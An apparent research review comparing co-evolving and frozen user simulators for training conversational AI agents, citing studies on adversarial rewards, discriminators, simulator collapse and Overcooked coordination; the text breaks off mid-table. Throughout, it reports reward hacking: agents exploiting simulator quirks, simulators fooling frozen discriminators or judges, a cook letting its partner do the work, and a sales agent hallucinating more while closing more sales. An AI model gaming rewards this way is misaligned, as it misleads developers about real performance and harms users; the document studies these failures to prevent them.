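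A penalty on wording would not have caught the convention about the hat, because a person had written the caption. Training with a partner that does not adapt addresses the cause more directly. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with a frozen listener, success with people rose by 1 to 6 points for three of them and fell by 3 points for the fourth. A speaker's success with the frozen listener also predicted its success with people, while success with the jointly trained listener did not. A developer who updates a simulator on shared reward therefore needs a held-out simulator to measure progress.

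### Adversarial reward and impossible users

With an adversarial reward, the simulator gains whenever the agent fails:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\; J(\pi,\sigma)$$

This gives neither side a reason to form a private code, but it rewards the simulator for producing users that no agent could serve. For example, a simulated director who never reveals the destination makes every travel agent fail. Dennis and colleagues' maze builder similarly walled off the goal.

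Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, added a penalty for invalid users. For a task with $m$ parts, the simulator's score for one conversation is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta\,(1-C)$$

Here $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed part $j$ and 0 otherwise. $C$ is 1 only if the user stated or confirmed every fact the task requires and was natural, consistent, not too repetitive, willing to make progress and committed to the assigned goal. Language models judge all of this. With $\beta = 5$, an invalid conversation scores −5 at best, while a valid one scores at least −1 even if the agent succeeds completely. The simulator therefore never scores higher by breaking these rules, provided the judges detect it.

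The researchers used this score to search for difficult users, rewriting the simulator's instructions over 20 conversations per task. In the retail section of τ-bench, the chance of succeeding in all four attempts fell from 32% to 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 32% to zero for Kimi K2.6. The judges accepted at least as many of these conversations at the first attempt as with the standard simulator. But the search did not always find the hardest user. On MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings, a hand-written user who asks for unavailable services lowered the chance of four successes further for all three agents tested.

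Sharma and colleagues tested frozen agents. In joint training, a simulator would face the same judges over thousands of updates, so it would have far more chances to find invalid users that the judges accept.

A penalty also leaves the invalid conversations in the training data. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied how much this matters in a related case with no simulated users. One small Qwen model wrote short Python programs as the proposer and predicted what they would print as the solver. The proposer received an adversarial reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate. A filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran without error and printed the same output both times it was run.

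With the filter on, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three reward combinations tested. With the filter off, it fell below 1% under all four, including those that checked the solver's answers against the program's true output. The proposer had started writing programs whose output varied from run to run, so even rewards based on the true output carried no useful information. Where the reward was agreement among the solver's own answers, the solver learned to repeat one answer whether or not it was right.

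The result held only partly in a second task, which used a miniature language whose programs always return one definite integer. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, but solvers rewarded for true answers stayed near their starting accuracy. The language itself ruled out ambiguous tasks, which the filter would otherwise have had to remove.

For user simulators, the equivalent is to discard a conversation in which the user broke the rules before either model learns from it. Shim and colleagues did something similar when they reran conversations with missing facts. With programs, the filter had to be strict. When Pu and colleagues let through 40% of the faulty programs, accuracy on the task fell to 0.4%. Letting through 5% from the start did almost no harm, but in another run, where they began letting through 5% after 150 steps, accuracy ended at 48%, compared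 with 69% when no faulty programs got through. Conversations are harder to check than programs, so a language model that judges whether a simulated customer stayed on task could easily miss more than 5% of the bad ones.

### How adversarial training can go in circles

Even if every simulated user is valid, the two models can chase each other without improving. Suppose the simulator can play three styles of customer, called rock, paper and scissors. The agent has three matching habits, plus a careful one that works moderately well with everyone. Its success rates are:

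| Agent's habit | Rock customer | Paper customer | Scissors customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Paper | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Scissors | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Careful | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The simulator starts as rock, and the agent learns paper and succeeds every time. The simulator then learns scissors, and the agent's success falls to zero. The agent switches to rock, the simulator to paper, the agent to scissors, and the simulator back to rock, so after three updates each they are where they began. The agent scores 100% in training at the end of each of its turns, but every habit it learns fails completely with one kind of customer. It never adopts the careful habit, which scores 60%, because another habit always scores 100% with the current simulator.

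Now suppose the developer saves each version of the simulator and trains the agent with all of them in equal shares.

| Round | New simulator | Agent trained with the newest version only | Agent trained with all versions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper (100%) | Paper (100%) |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock (100%) | Rock (75%) |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors (100%) | Careful (60%) |
| 4 | Rock, if the agent plays scissors | Paper (100%) | Careful (60%) |

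By the third round, each specialised habit scores 100% with one saved version of the simulator, 50% with another and 0% with the third, for an average of 50%. The careful habit now does best, and the cycle ends because the simulator can't lower that habit's success by changing style.

If the careful habit did not exist, the three others would tie at 50%, and the agent could still drift among them. Its best policy would be to choose one at random for each conversation, which would guarantee an average of 50% with any customer. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* similarly proves that, in its own game, if both sides learn by methods that do nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed choice, the averages of their past strategies settle down even if the latest strategies keep moving. The proof requires the payoff to have a convenient mathematical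 shape, which it generally lacks when a neural network's weights are being trained.

Limiting how strongly each round concentrates on the hardest cases also helped. On a simulated hopping robot, the simulator's error in sensitive situations was 0.140 with ordinary fitting, 0.119 when the extra weight on difficult data was capped at 10, and 0.077 when it was capped at 3.

Saving old versions turns a single co-evolving simulator into a population, because the agent now trains with several different simulators, one per conversation. These versions all come from one language model, so they may share its flaws, as personas do. Any version that played an impossible user also stays in the pool unless the developer removes it.

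### Realism reward and the limits of human data

A realism reward is independent of whether the agent succeeds. One way to provide it is to train a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones. If $D$ is the probability it gives that a person wrote the messages $u_1,\dots,u_n$, the simulator's objective is

$$\max_{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D(u_1,\dots,u_n)\right]$$

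*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban et al., 2026) used a version of this to train UserLM-2.0, a simulator built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The simulator received a point for naturalness if $D$ exceeded 0.5, and further reward for conveying the whole task and ending the conversation at the right time. It received no reward if the conversation failed basic checks, for example because it copied out the task description.

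The choice of detector made a large difference. The table shows how often at least one of three detectors classified a simulated conversation as human, and the average probability of "human" given by the strictest detector, which the researchers trained specifically on that simulator's conversations.

| Naturalness reward | Fooled at least one detector | Strictest detector |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 25.3% |
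| None | 42.0% | 6.6% |
| Discriminator trained once, then frozen | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Language model that rates naturalness | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Language model that compares with the real conversation | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 9.4% |

The frozen discriminator gave worse results than no naturalness reward at all. The simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably fooled the discriminator, exploiting it just as an agent can exploit a simulator. Retraining the discriminator largely prevented this. Each retraining used half its data from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, which should make it harder for the simulator to return to an earlier exploit.

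The last column shows that, even with regular retraining, the strictest detector could recognise the finished simulator more easily than the original. Training did make the simulator much better at conveying its task, and the share of conversations that were both natural and faithful to the task rose from 27.8% to 46.2%. That increase came from better fidelity, while realism stayed roughly the same.

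Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had more success with a language model as judge. It read a user's earlier messages and two candidate replies, one real and one simulated, and rated from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be the person's own, with 7 favouring the simulated reply. The reward for a rating $s$ was

$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

In early trials, simulators had learned to exploit the judge by writing replies that seemed far more human than the real ones. With the cap at 5, such replies earned no more than replies that seemed slightly more human than the real ones. Human judges later chose the simulated chat reply over the real one 57% of the time. They would choose a perfect imitation 50% of the time, so the simulator may still have been exaggerating whatever people take as signs of a human writer. The judge rated single replies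 and could see the person's history, whereas Gul and colleagues had judges assess whole conversations, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Neither experiment updated an agent. If the agent were updated, both rewards would depend on human conversations with its earlier versions. Wang and colleagues' method compares the simulator's reply with a real reply to the same message, so it can reward a simulator only in conversations that have already taken place.

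The discriminator for UserLM-2.0 can score new conversations, but only from the user's messages. Gul and colleagues left out the assistant's messages because the assistants in the human records had a different style from the one used in training, and the discriminator could separate real from simulated conversations perfectly by that difference alone. The reward therefore doesn't measure whether a user's reply is a believable reaction to what the agent has just said. If the agent learns to ask for a budget first, and no past agent did, the discriminator may give a realistic answer a low score because its training data had nothing similar. Periodically collecting conversations between people and the current agent would address this, much as policy-aware learning gathers real data in each round.

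## How well have agents trained with a co-evolving simulator performed?

Agents trained with an updated simulator have mostly outscored agents trained with a frozen one, including in some tests with users that were new to both groups of agents. But the main results are hard to interpret because in some studies the simulated user became easier to serve, and in others the developers changed other things besides the simulated user.

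### Joint training from 2017 to 2021

Researchers trained dialogue systems and simulated users together before large language models existed. *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (Liu and Lane, 2017) used two small networks, one acting as an agent that finds restaurants and the other simulating a user looking for one. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this the first attempt to train both sides of a task-oriented conversation by reinforcement learning.

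The agent and the user simulator, both neural networks, first imitated recorded conversations and then shared a reward for progress on the user's request. One network learned for 100 conversations while the other stayed frozen, and then they swapped. Success rose from 35.3% to 50.6% when only the agent learned, and to 64.7% when both did. But the tests paired the trained agent with the trained simulator, so the extra 14 points could come from a better agent or a more helpful simulator.

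Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020), in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, ran a test that helps separate the two. They updated both sides throughout training, with a shared reward for completing travel and restaurant bookings and separate rewards for each role. The user, for example, lost reward for requesting information before stating all its requirements. They then tested the agents with a held-out rule-based user:

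| Training | Success with its own partner | Success with the held-out user |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.7% | 84.2% |
| Liu and Lane's alternating method | 64.6% | 82.5% |
| Takanobu and colleagues' method | 70.1% | 87.7% |

Their method gained 20 points with the familiar partner but only 3.5 with the unfamiliar user. The alternating method gained 15 points with its partner and lost nearly 2 with the unfamiliar user.

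Joint training mainly improved the simulated user, which learned to explain its needs well. Training only the user by reinforcement learning raised the pair's success rate from 49.7% to 60.2%, while training only the agent raised it to 51.1%. The jointly trained user also succeeded 83.7% of the time with a held-out rule-based agent, up from 51.7%.

Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, gave the agent and the user simulator separate rewards after every turn. The simulator earned reward for supplying new information or answering a question, and lost reward for repeating itself. The pair's success rate rose from 58.0% to 70.3% when only the agent learned and to 73.0% when both did, so training the simulator as well added 2.7 percentage points.

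In both of the later studies, people evaluated conversations between the two models but never talked to the agent themselves. In Takanobu and colleagues' study, crowdworkers compared pairs of conversations. On task success, they preferred the new method for 64 of 100 user goals and the alternating method for 12. In Tseng and colleagues' study, 14 assessors judged 400 conversations. In 70.5% of comparisons, they found the simulated user more human-like after joint training than when it had only imitated people.

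These systems used reinforcement learning to choose among a limited set of actions, such as asking for a price, while templates or a separately trained component supplied the wording. The agent and simulator therefore had less room to develop private conventions than language models that write freely.

### Customers that learn to be realistic

*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence for updating a language-model user. Its agent phones potential car buyers and asks permission to add them as contacts on WeChat, a messaging app. The agent and the simulated customer are separate Qwen models, both first fine-tuned on this task, for which the researchers had about 50,000 real sales calls.

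Each model then trains with GRPO on its own reward, which DeepSeek V4 Pro scores. The agent's reward depends mostly on the outcome of the call, and the customer's on how realistically it behaves and how rationally it decides. The customer is updated half as often as the agent, with a learning rate one tenth as large. In a fifth of the iterations, the agent trains against an earlier version of the customer, which helps prevent cycling.

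The test used 500 new customer profiles, played by a simulator that shared no weights, prompts or reward rules with any training system. Each agent held three conversations per profile. The headline measure counts a profile as a success if at least one of the three conversations succeeded, which makes success look more common than it was. The last column gives the share of all conversations that succeeded, calculated from the published figures for the 9-billion-parameter agent:

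| Customer during reinforcement learning | At least one success in three | All conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 62.8% | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen customer, frozen | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, frozen | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| Three large models, frozen | 64.2% | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen customer, updated | 89.6% | 58.9% |

Updating the fine-tuned customer instead of freezing it raised the agent's success by 16 points, and the agent also beat the one trained with the much larger DeepSeek model. Some of this gain may come from keeping earlier versions of the customer, which amounts to a small population. Training with the frozen mixture of three models worked surprisingly badly, given that one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was a much better training partner alone.

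Agents that made more sales did not always provide better service. A 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 22.9% of conversations after training with the updated customer and 15.1% after training with the frozen one, but its hallucination rate rose from 9.7% to 28.6%. This may be partly because a simulated customer cannot check a false claim about a car. The larger agent did not have this problem.

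The researchers also used a bargaining game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. An agent trained with a frozen Qwen model reached agreement with that model 89.7% of the time, but only 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 79.4% with GLM-5.2. A co-trained agent reached agreement 97.4% of the time with its partner, 98.4% with DeepSeek and 94.8% with GLM, both of which were unfamiliar to it.

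Training with a frozen partner did not always cause such a drop. The agent trained with frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro reached agreement 86.4% of the time with that model and 88.4% with GLM-5.2. It reached agreement only 46.2% of the time with a copy of itself, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of exploitation. But their co-trained agent's rate also fell when it bargained with a copy of itself, to 71.9%, and two copies of one agent may just be bad at bargaining with each other.

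### Users that learn to resist

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, reward the simulated user for resisting the agent within reason. Their system, MASP, covers tasks such as persuading people to donate to charity and bargaining over a price. A frozen model reads the conversation and estimates the user's beliefs, desires and intentions. If $\Delta s$ is how far one exchange moves the user towards the agent's goal, the user's reward is

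$$r_U = -w_1\,\Delta s + w_2\,q$$

where $q$ is 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether a judge finds the reply rational, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are fixed weights. The agent earns reward for moving the user and for estimating the user's state correctly. The two take turns learning by GRPO.

A 4-billion-parameter agent persuaded 78.8% of deliberately difficult simulated users to donate, compared with 57.6% for an agent that had only imitated conversations and 61.6% for one that relied on a planner. The setups differed in more than whether the simulated user learned, so these results do not show how much the user's updates contributed.

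The bargaining results show that the success rate alone can be misleading. With an easy-going user, the trained agent succeeded 68.9% of the time, but only 7.3% of the time when success also required the user to behave rationally. With a difficult user, the figures were 62.1% and 25.9%. The training reward may also have a weakness. The simulated user earns reward when the frozen model detects no progress, so it could learn phrasings that hide progress from that model, much as UserLM-2.0 learned to fool a frozen discriminator.

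Joint training can also aim for an outcome other than success or failure. In *Joint Training Optimization*, Wu and Hicke train a simulated doctor and patient so that the patient discloses a chosen amount. Both models share this target and train without existing conversations or human labels. Several rounds of training came closer to the target than the baseline, but the samples were small and the trend was noisy. Without human data, the pair could meet the target with the simulated patient behaving in ways that no real patient would.

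### EAU's coding agent

The simulated user in *EAU* (October 2026) does not learn from a reward. A coding agent (Claude Code in most of the experiments) supervises the training run and edits the user along with much else. At fixed intervals, it reads conversations, tool calls, rewards and training statistics, and looks for the cause of any problem. It can then change:

- the simulator's rules, persona prompts and temperature
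- the rewards for partial progress
- limits such as the maximum number of turns
- the settings of the learning method.

A program checks that each new value is within a permitted range and loads the change without stopping the run. The coding agent can make the task harder only after the trained agent's recent success rate reaches 80%. It keeps notes on what worked and can abandon a run and start again, with at most five runs per experiment.

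Two kinds of user take part in training. One is CoSER, a Llama model fine-tuned to play characters. The other follows written rules. When the agent asks a question, the rules look for a matching fact in the hidden task description and return it. Other rules control how many facts one reply may contain and how often the user volunteers information. The training program chooses between the two users at random:

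$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{rules}} & \text{with probability } \epsilon \\ u_{\text{LLM}} & \text{with probability } 1-\epsilon \end{cases}$$

The rules make it possible to control exactly what the user reveals, while the language model supplies more natural and varied replies.

The agents learned with PPO, which is older than GRPO and uses a second network to predict future reward. The main tests were UserGym, a collection of conversational tasks, and ColBench, in which the agent writes a Python function from an incomplete description and must ask a colleague for the missing details. GPT-4o-mini played the user in all the tests. It was not the default user in training, so the agents were tested with one held-out simulator and no people.

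| Measure and agent size | Plain PPO | InfoPO, the strongest earlier method | *EAU* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, 4 billion | 0.462 | 0.545 | 0.627 |
| Overall score, 7 billion | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.624 |
| ColBench success, 4 billion | 20.0% | 43.9% | 60.0% |
| ColBench success, 7 billion | 24.0% | 42.6% | 53.3% |

The overall scores are 15.0% and 14.7% higher than those of InfoPO. The published table gives 0.615 for the larger agent, but its nine component scores average 0.624, which matches the stated gain. The smaller agent had the largest relative gain, 36.7%, rising from 43.9% to 60.0% on ColBench.

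Two of the UserGym tasks did not appear in training. On one, which involves clarifying a vague request, the smaller agent scored 2.023 against InfoPO's 1.862. On the other, a guessing game, it scored 0.512, the same as plain PPO and slightly below InfoPO's 0.542.

For agents trained and tested on τ²-bench, average success rose from 18.5% with plain PPO to 21.5%. Adding the coding agent to InfoPO raised its average from 18.0% to 21.0%, but success in the retail section fell from 24.4% to 20.0%.

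### How much of the gain comes from changing the user?

Very little of EAU's gain can be traced to the simulated user. In a separate comparison on ColBench, the smaller agent succeeded 20.0% of the time after training with the language-model user alone, 17.7% with the rule-based user alone and 21.3% with an equal mixture. The mixture's 1.3-point advantage over the language-model user alone is well within the noise and far smaller than the full system's 40-point gain over plain PPO.

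That comparison used fixed users, so changes made during training could still have helped. But *EAU* includes a log of the changes in two ColBench runs, and it records no change to the user's rules with a measured benefit:

| Change to the rule-based user | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three facts per reply instead of one | Long replies gave away the reference solution | Reversed |
| Volunteer information more often | Success rose, but the agent's question rate fell from 40% to 26% | Reversed |
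| Different thresholds for matching a question to a fact | No difference larger than the noise | Inconclusive |

Two other controls on what the user could reveal did not work as intended. One failed to stop the user from repeating facts it had already given, and the other filtered the wrong kind of fact. The probability of drawing the rule-based user stayed at 0.5 throughout. The controls listed for ColBench do not include temperature, and the persona could not be changed there.

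The gain more likely came from changes elsewhere. For instance, the coding agent found that a faulty counter of the agent's questions had deadlocked 41% of conversations, a fault that was later fixed, according to the log. The coding agent had also abandoned the first three ColBench runs because of serious problems. Fixing such faults could improve training a great deal, but nobody measured the effect of each repair.

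In the remaining ablation, a coding agent received only a general instruction to improve training, without the rule-based user or the instructions for intervening during a run. The smaller agent's success rate on ColBench was 20.7%, nearly the same as with plain PPO. Something in the full system clearly matters, but this test removed several parts at once, so it does not show whether changing the user made the difference. A direct test would let the coding agent change everything except the user.

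The log shows why it is useful to read conversations during training. Success rose when the user volunteered more information, because the agent no longer had to ask for it, and a developer who looked only at the success rate would have kept that change.

*EAU* also cites two other 2026 systems, which adapt an agent's training tasks or data instead of a simulated user. FrogNano synthesises new coding tasks as its agent trains, and CoEvolve changes its agent's training data.

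### Calibrated Interactive RL aligns its simulator once

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, make a mathematical case for keeping a simulator close to real users. Let $\delta_t$ measure how much the simulator's reply at turn $t$ differs from a real user's, averaged over the conversations that the agent would have with real people. An unrealistic reply changes the history that every later turn builds on. If $\Delta_t$ is the mismatch between real and simulated histories, then

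$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \delta_t$$

If the agent can earn or lose at most $R_{\max}$ per turn, adding up the mismatches over $H$ turns gives

$$\left\lvert J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right\rvert \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

If the error is $\delta$ at every turn, the sum is $\delta H(H+1)/2$, which is $28\delta$ for seven turns and $105\delta$ for fourteen, so doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the bound. A similar bound applies to an agent that trains on recorded conversations, because its own replies would have led to different histories.

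The bound gives the largest possible gap, not the expected one, and it is quadratic only if the agent can earn reward at every turn. In the experiments, the reward came only at the end, so the same argument gives a bound of $R_{\max}\sum_i \delta_i$, which grows in proportion to the number of turns.

The definition of $\delta_t$ supports repeated updating because it depends on the current agent's conversations. However, the method aligns the simulator once and freezes it before training the agent, so the simulator does not co-evolve.

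Wang and colleagues aligned the simulator by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the user's messages in multi-turn conversations. According to their appendix, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote these messages while playing the user, although they describe the messages as human. The same model played the user in the final tests. In effect, they aligned the training user with the test user, so the results provide little evidence about real people.

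The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, tested on a mathematics tutoring task and a document-editing task. BLEU here measures overlap with the intended document.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Recorded conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Simulator prompted to act as a user | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Aligned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

In mathematics, the aligned simulator's lead over the prompted one is small compared with the variation between repeated evaluations (standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.4 points). The difference is much clearer in editing, where training with the prompted simulator made the agent worse than it had been before training, and aligning the simulator prevented this. The comparison supports using a better frozen simulator but provides no evidence about updating the simulator during training.

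### Exploitation under long training

Agents can train for a long time before exploitation becomes visible. In the LOGIGEN temperature experiment, the decline with the unfamiliar user began only after about 600 updates, or perhaps 300,000 conversations. The agents in Calibrated Interactive RL trained for only 10 updates (about 80,000 conversations) in mathematics and 20 updates (about 160,000) in editing. The two logged ColBench runs of *EAU* each had 624 updates and about 200,000 conversations. The tasks and models differ too much to infer a threshold from these numbers, but the shorter runs could easily have ended before exploitation outweighed learning.

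A final score above the baseline can also hide a decline, since the agent may have peaked halfway through training and then begun to exploit its simulator. Takanobu and colleagues did track success with the held-out user over 300 rounds of training, and for their method it fluctuated but trended upward. This is encouraging, though their agent chose from a fixed list of actions and had fewer ways to exploit a user than a language model does.

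A stronger test would start two agents with the same simulator, freeze it for one and update it for the other, and keep the rewards, settings and number of conversations the same. Training would continue well past the point where the agent with the frozen simulator began to do worse with unfamiliar users. At regular intervals, both agents would talk to several held-out simulators and to real people. Researchers would also need to check whether the updated simulator still behaved like a person, because an agent can switch from exploiting the simulator's old quirks to exploiting new ones introduced by training.

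## What happened when the two approaches were compared directly?

In the main comparison in conversation, by Yu and colleagues, agents did better with unfamiliar users after training with several simulators that were also learning than after training with one frozen simulator. Because the simulators differed in both number and whether they learned, the comparison can't show which change helped. Researchers have come closer to separating the two effects in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Agents trained with many frozen partners worked better with people than agents whose partners kept learning, but this seems to have depended on including unskilled partners among the frozen ones.

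### Simulator collapse

Developers usually train language models to give answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to favour text that sounds familiar, so this training pushes a model towards its most typical answer. When such a model plays the user, it keeps giving its dominant response, and the agent learns a narrow strategy that exploits it. Yu and colleagues call this simulator collapse.

They also give a formal account, but a small example is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose an agent asks people to donate to a charity. Half of real people first want to know where the money goes, 30% say they can't afford it, and 20% say they already give elsewhere. If $p(y)$ is the share of people who give response $y$, a collapsed simulator might give it with probability

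$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{\gamma}}$$

where an exponent $\gamma$ above 1 exaggerates whatever is already common. At $\gamma = 4$, the simulator asks where the money goes 87% of the time, pleads poverty 11% of the time and mentions other charities 2% of the time.

An agent that immediately explains where the money goes persuades 90% of the people who wanted to know that and 10% of the others. An agent that asks about the person's concern before arguing persuades 60% of everyone.

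| Strategy | Success with real people | Success with the collapsed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Explain at once where the money goes | 50% | 79% |
| Ask about the person's concern first | 60% | 60% |

Training would favour the strategy that works less well with people. The narrow pitch scores higher once the simulator gives its most common response more than 62.5% of the time, which takes an exponent of about 1.8.

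The agent also gets little practice with other kinds of users. In about 32% of GRPO groups of eight attempts, the collapsed simulator would open with the same concern all eight times. Eight real people chosen at random would all ask where the money goes only 0.4% of the time. Yu and colleagues report that the agent's behaviour also becomes less varied when it trains with a single simulator.

### Verbalized Sampling

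Their simpler remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes what the simulator has to produce. The prompt asks for several possible replies, each with a probability, and the program draws one of them. After the agent's opening appeal, the simulated donor might list these:

| Possible reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Where would my money go? | 0.45 |
| Money is tight this month. | 0.30 |
| I already give to an animal shelter. | 0.15 |
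| I never donate online. | 0.10 |

With these probabilities, immediately explaining where the money goes would succeed 46% of the time, so asking about the person's concern becomes the better strategy again.

Verbalized Sampling asks a model for a list of replies. When asked for one reply, a model tends to give the most typical one, but a typical list contains different replies. The method therefore varies whole messages, while raising the temperature, as in the LOGIGEN experiment, makes the choice of every word more random.

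The probabilities are still only the model's estimates of how people would reply, and the list leaves out any reply the model doesn't generate. *MIMESIS* showed that leading models tend to be lenient when they play customers, and choosing from a list of lenient replies would still produce a lenient customer. The simulator must also write several messages for each one it uses, so every conversation takes more compute.

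### Co-Training

Co-Training trains the agent with a population of simulators and trains the simulators too, so that the agent can't overfit to the response that works best on one simulator. Yu and colleagues tested both methods on three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, in which the agent asks someone to donate to charity; the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench; and CooperBench, which tests how well coding agents work together.

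Verbalized Sampling raised success with held-out partners by up to 9% over training with a single simulator, and Co-Training raised it by up to 14%. Both methods also kept the agent's behaviour varied. The gain was similar in a study with real people.

The "up to" figures are the best results, so the typical gains were smaller. If the gains are relative, a 14% gain would raise a success rate from 50% to 57%. The human study matters most because Suh and colleagues found that a 20-point gain with a training simulator could come with no detectable gain with people.

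Verbalized Sampling uses one frozen simulator, and its largest gain was nearly two thirds the size of Co-Training's. A better prompt may therefore provide much of the benefit, although these two gains may come from different benchmarks. Co-Training's lead over single-simulator training is not evidence that one co-evolving simulator is better or worse than a varied population.

One conversational experiment, the car-sales study in *IB-RL*, tested the two approaches separately. The agent trained with a single updated customer did far better than the agent trained with a frozen mixture of three large models. But the mixture was a weak baseline, because training with one of its members alone worked much better, and only the updated customer had been fine-tuned on the sales task.

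### Cooperation with strangers in Overcooked

Games offer a cleaner comparison because researchers can create partners from scratch and control exactly how they learn. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. They can't talk, so each must predict the other's actions from its movements.

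Programs that practise against copies of themselves have beaten human experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that cooperation is different. In their example, an agent that expects a perfect opponent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 if the opponent blunders. An agent that expects a perfect partner plans for 8 but gets 1 if the partner blunders, because its plan depended on the partner playing well. Customer-service conversations are mostly cooperative, so this difference matters for user simulators.

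They compared three ways to train a cook:

- In self-play, the agent's partner is a copy of itself, so the partner changes whenever the agent does. This corresponds to one updated simulator.
- In population-based training, three agents practise in every possible pairing. The program periodically replaces the worst performer with a copy of the best, with slightly altered learning settings. This corresponds to many updated simulators.
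- In the third method, the partner is a frozen imitation of human play. This corresponds to one frozen, human-trained simulator.

To make the human imitation, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained one network on half of the recordings to serve as the training partner, and a second on the other half to stand in for people in tests. The imitations sometimes got stuck walking into things, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random after three steps in one place.

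Both the self-play agents and the population did very well with partners trained the same way and far worse with the stand-in. The agents had developed movement conventions that only they followed. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one and waited there for a person who was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to move in one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way. The agent trained with the human imitation used both pots and usually let the other cook choose the route.

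Training with three updated partners did not solve the problem. The population failed in ways similar to self-play, though the details differed. Replacing the worst member with a copy of the best probably contributed to these failures, because each replacement makes the three agents more alike.

In most kitchens, an agent that trained from the start with a frozen, competent imitation of a human never learned to cook well. It exploited the simulator by letting its partner do the work and collecting the shared reward. The researchers avoided this by starting the agent in self-play and gradually switching to the human imitation.

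They then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human imitation outscored the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than the agents trained through self-play (p = 0.01) and with the population (p < 0.01).

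The lead was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the agent's habits, for example by stepping out of a corner that it always tried to cross. The simulated stand-in for a person couldn't learn, so it kept getting in the way. A cooperative person can partly hide an agent's private conventions, as the helpful players in *UserRL* did when they raised scores in guessing games.

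The result also depended on which games were included. The researchers removed 41 games, some because the recording was broken and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They think these people were testing the agent's limits. When they put the uncooperative games back, the lead over the population remained significant, but the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Some real users will also test a chatbot's limits, so the analysis that includes those games is the better guide to deployment.

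Carroll and colleagues considered whether the human imitation helped because its erratic behavior led the agent into a wider range of situations, rather than because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but left open the possibility that enough variety could replace human data. They could not test that possibility because none of their three methods used a frozen population.

### Fictitious Co-Play

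Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, ran that test with a method they call Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 cooks separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights.
2. Save three versions of each cook: the untrained one, the one that earned about half of its final reward, and the finished one.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

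Separate training matters because many habits in a kitchen are arbitrary. In the ring-shaped kitchen, going clockwise works as well as going anticlockwise, provided both cooks agree. Each of the 32 cooks settles on its own habits, and the new agent has to work with all of them. Freezing the cooks matters because a partner that kept learning could adjust to the agent, and the agent would then not have to adjust to it.

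The comparison covered all four cells of the grid. Agents trained with the frozen population, through self-play, in a population of 32 cooks that learned together in random pairings, or with a frozen imitation of human play. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and network design, and trained for a billion time steps.

The 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games in five kitchens and met several kinds of agent in random order. They earned 10 cents per dish. The average bonus was $6.74, which equals about 67 dishes per person, or 3.4 per game across all the agents.

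People delivered the most dishes with the agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play. The table shows each method's lead over self-play in standard errors, where a lead of 2 is unlikely to be chance. The co-trained population's lead is approximate because it comes from subtracting one published lead from another.

| Training partners | Grid cell | Lead over self-play with people |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | One, updated | – |
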